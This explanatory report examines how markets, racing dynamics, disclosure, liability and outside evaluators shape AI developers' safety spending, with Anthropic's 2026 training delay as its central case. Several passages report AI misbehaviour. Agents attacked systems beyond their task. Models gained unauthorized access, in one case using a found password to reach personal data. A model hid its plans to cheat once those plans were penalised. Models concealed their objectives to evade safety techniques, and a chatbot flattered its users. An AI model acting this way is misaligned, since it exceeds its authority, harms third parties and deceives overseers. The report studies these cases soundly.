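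Releasing a model a month late would cost much less than that. Most customers would keep using the previous model, and part of the 80 percent must come from existing customers who moved to a newer version. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million. If the extra weeks lowered the chance of a visible failure by one percentage point, the delay would pay for itself only if that failure would cost at least about $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. The threshold would be lower if only part of the revenue were profit, and higher if customers left for a rival's newer model and never came back.

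Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow for the company, and thought its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. If that is right, a few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its sales.

Anthropic nevertheless postponed pre-training a new model to protect the model's weights, according to the prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training, the first stage of building a model, produces the numbers called weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

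On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next frontier Claude model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety-related work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

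Customers can't see how well a developer guards its models' weights, so they probably haven't demanded better protection. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to guard its weights, because a thief would get a product that was very expensive to build. Protecting them is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to devote resources to other people's safety than its stated plan to spend time on alignment (making models behave as people intend).

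Anthropic's shareholders have little power to stop such delays. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Developers that answer to ordinary shareholders may find it harder to give up revenue.

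### Why racing developers cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

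Suppose two teams both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or it can lower its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It prefers to win if se is greater than Δ. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting its rival is therefore

s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster.

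If capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know one another's capabilities, because teams that learn they are nearly tied cut safety to almost nothing.

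The teams in the model cut safety even though they would lose everything in a disaster. Fear of a failure does not make a developer careful if losing to a rival seems nearly as bad. But the model has only one failure, at the end, so nobody can learn from a smaller one. It also has no customers, and a team that comes second benefits only from the winner's success. Real developers release AI models every few months, and several earn billions of dollars without leading.

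Askell and colleagues described how developers of ordinary AI products could race to the bottom on safety. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, share the benefits of being careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and all suffer if everyone is careless.

In the invented example at the start of this report, a firm and its rival each ended up $50 million a year worse off when both skipped the tests than if both had run them. Now suppose each failure also costs the other firm $4 billion, because customers lose trust in the whole product category. The loss to each firm when both skip the tests then rises to $90 million a year. The two would gain nearly twice as much as before by agreeing to test, but either could still gain $250 million by breaking the agreement. Fear of each other's failures can therefore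 give developers more reason to negotiate, but they still need some way to check that the others are testing.

### When a developer's customers pay for its mistakes

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled less serious failures in a market with one AI developer and several competing businesses that use its model. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly.

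An agency's cost for each sale is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the extra cost of accidents, and β measures how much additional data helps. If β is 0.5, halving the extra cost takes four times as much data. The developer's data make every agency's chatbot safer, while an agency's own data help only that agency.

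Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from the others, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend. The extra spending may still benefit travellers.

A developer may spend too little on safety training because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose $10 million of training would save ten agencies $2 million each. If the developer can negotiate only 40 percent of the $20 million in savings, it receives $8 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training.

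Tsoy also found that a legal minimum level of safety increases safety spending, although a strict minimum lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

The model probably understates a developer's reasons to be careful, since Anthropic expects failures to hurt its own reputation, but Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is liable for accidents. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which is a larger limitation. Tsoy assumes that more data steadily reduces accidents and that the agencies stay in business to pay for those that remain. The result for travel agencies therefore doesn't show that competition would prevent a disaster.

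### Does a careful developer draw its rivals upward?

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives hiring as an example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

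Recruits are a more plausible source of pressure on developers than customers are. Few people can build the most capable models, and those who can are better able than the public to judge a developer's hidden safety margins. But Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals.

The spread of safety policies offers some support. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments also contributed to this spread. Britain asked developers for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish such policies at another summit in Seoul in May 2024.

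Developers have been less willing to keep promises that could put them behind competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The clause makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on its least careful competitor, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard.

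In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its original commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that stopping by itself would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. It also promised more detailed public reports on risk.

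By September, Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. This is the best evidence here that one developer's visible failure can make another more careful, although faster progress alone might have persuaded him.

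The essay proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators this access. After reading the prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would not slow down unless others did too. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay on its own.

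Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. The leading company has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, since that could preserve its lead. Anthropic's own delay is more convincing than a call for everyone to slow down, because the delay gave rivals time to catch up.

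So far, developers have copied policies and reports more readily than limits on their speed. The November delay does not fit that pattern, but it is too recent to tell whether any rival will follow.

### Which failures do developers fix?

Developers act quickly when users can share a failure as a screenshot. In April 2025, users mocked a ChatGPT update for its excessive flattery, which led OpenAI to begin withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought before the launch that the model seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users in small trials liked it.

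Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to notice, because it develops over months and no single answer reveals it. In March 2025, before the scandals began, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial that looked for it in nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although people who were already lonely may have used it more.

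That October, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The timing suggests the lawsuit or the embarrassment over its model's flattery sped this up. But turning research into a reliable test takes time, so OpenAI might have added the test anyway.

Developers may put too much effort into failures that the public can see, like teachers who concentrate on what exams measure. Training an AI model against visible misbehaviour may also teach it to hide that misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalized the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave many of them out but continued to cheat. A developer that judged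 safety by the written plans would have thought the model was cheating less.

According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result".

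### What do developers tell outsiders?

Selling shares gave Anthropic a strong legal reason to be frank. Mills reports that the company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

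However, a prospectus is meant to protect investors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticized the filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else. Outsiders can learn from the filing that a catastrophe might reduce Anthropic's profits, but not how likely they are to be hurt by one.

Frankness can also backfire. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines found mentioning a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings, but they were betting on its profits.

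Employees are another source of information about hidden risks. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

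Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to restrict information, since details about a model may help thieves or competitors. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious if they aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator. Clear written rules would reduce that fear.

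### Why a catastrophe escapes market discipline

Suppose a firm worth $25 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's average loss is only $2.5 million a year because it can't lose more than its own value. If it could remove the risk for $20 million a year, the public would gain $100 million a year, but the firm would lose $17.5 million, and a competitor that skipped the precaution could charge less.

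Customers are unlikely to correct this. Most victims of a catastrophe would be people who never bought the product, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. Customers also couldn't tell from the firm's record that it was dangerous before a catastrophe happened. The firm has a 99.8 percent chance of going 20 years without one, which would leave it with the same clean record as a firm that had removed the risk.

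The firm's managers would have their own reasons to avoid a disaster that might kill them and their families. But as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, they may still take the risk if they think that a rival will otherwise win or that someone else will cause the disaster anyway.

### Finding the danger before the failure

Requiring developers to report incidents and near misses is the obvious remedy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve harm that has already happened. One exception is when a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe.

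The law's largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is too small to change a decision about a major failure. In the earlier example, hiding a failure was profitable if the chance of exposure was below 50 percent. Adding the fine lowers that threshold only to 49.95 percent.

Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. To encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. A similar system for AI could let developers learn from one another's mistakes without each one becoming a news story. But customers couldn't use it to choose the safer developer, because the reports wouldn't identify who was involved.

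Outside evaluators can look for dangers that nobody has reported. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with these evaluators inside the company, and he wants a law requiring other leading developers to accept them. In the September essay, he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

How honestly evaluators report depends a great deal on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. Evaluators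 chosen by an AI developer could feel the same pressure to please their client. Models are also much harder to measure than pollution, so even honest evaluators could miss something.

The racing model suggests that evaluators should be careful about what they publish. Telling every developer how close its rivals are could make the race more dangerous. Confirming that each developer has kept its promises would help developers trust an agreement to slow down.

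Liability could make developers pay for a dangerous design before it causes a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose the fault behind the invented firm's 1-in-10,000 risk also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 million of harm. To make the firm bear the catastrophe's average cost of $100 million a year, a court would have to charge it an extra $10 billion ($100 million divided by 0.01) for the smaller accident. Because the firm could pay that, it would do better to spend the $20 million to remove the fault.

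That award would be 2,000 times the harm done. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages could seldom exceed nine times the compensation, so Weil's approach would probably need new legislation. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. And the approach fails if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

Insurers could charge careless developers more if they can tell which ones are careless, and they would have a reason to inspect because their own money would be at risk. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear operators share about $16 billion of cover for an accident. If the invented firm had that much cover, its premium for a 1-in-10,000 risk would be about $1.6 million a year before the insurer's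 costs, which is less than 2 percent of the average harm.

Insurance and ordinary liability can deal with failures that a company or its insurers can pay for. For larger failures, governments would have to require precautions in advance. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. He also wants a law to block developers from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.
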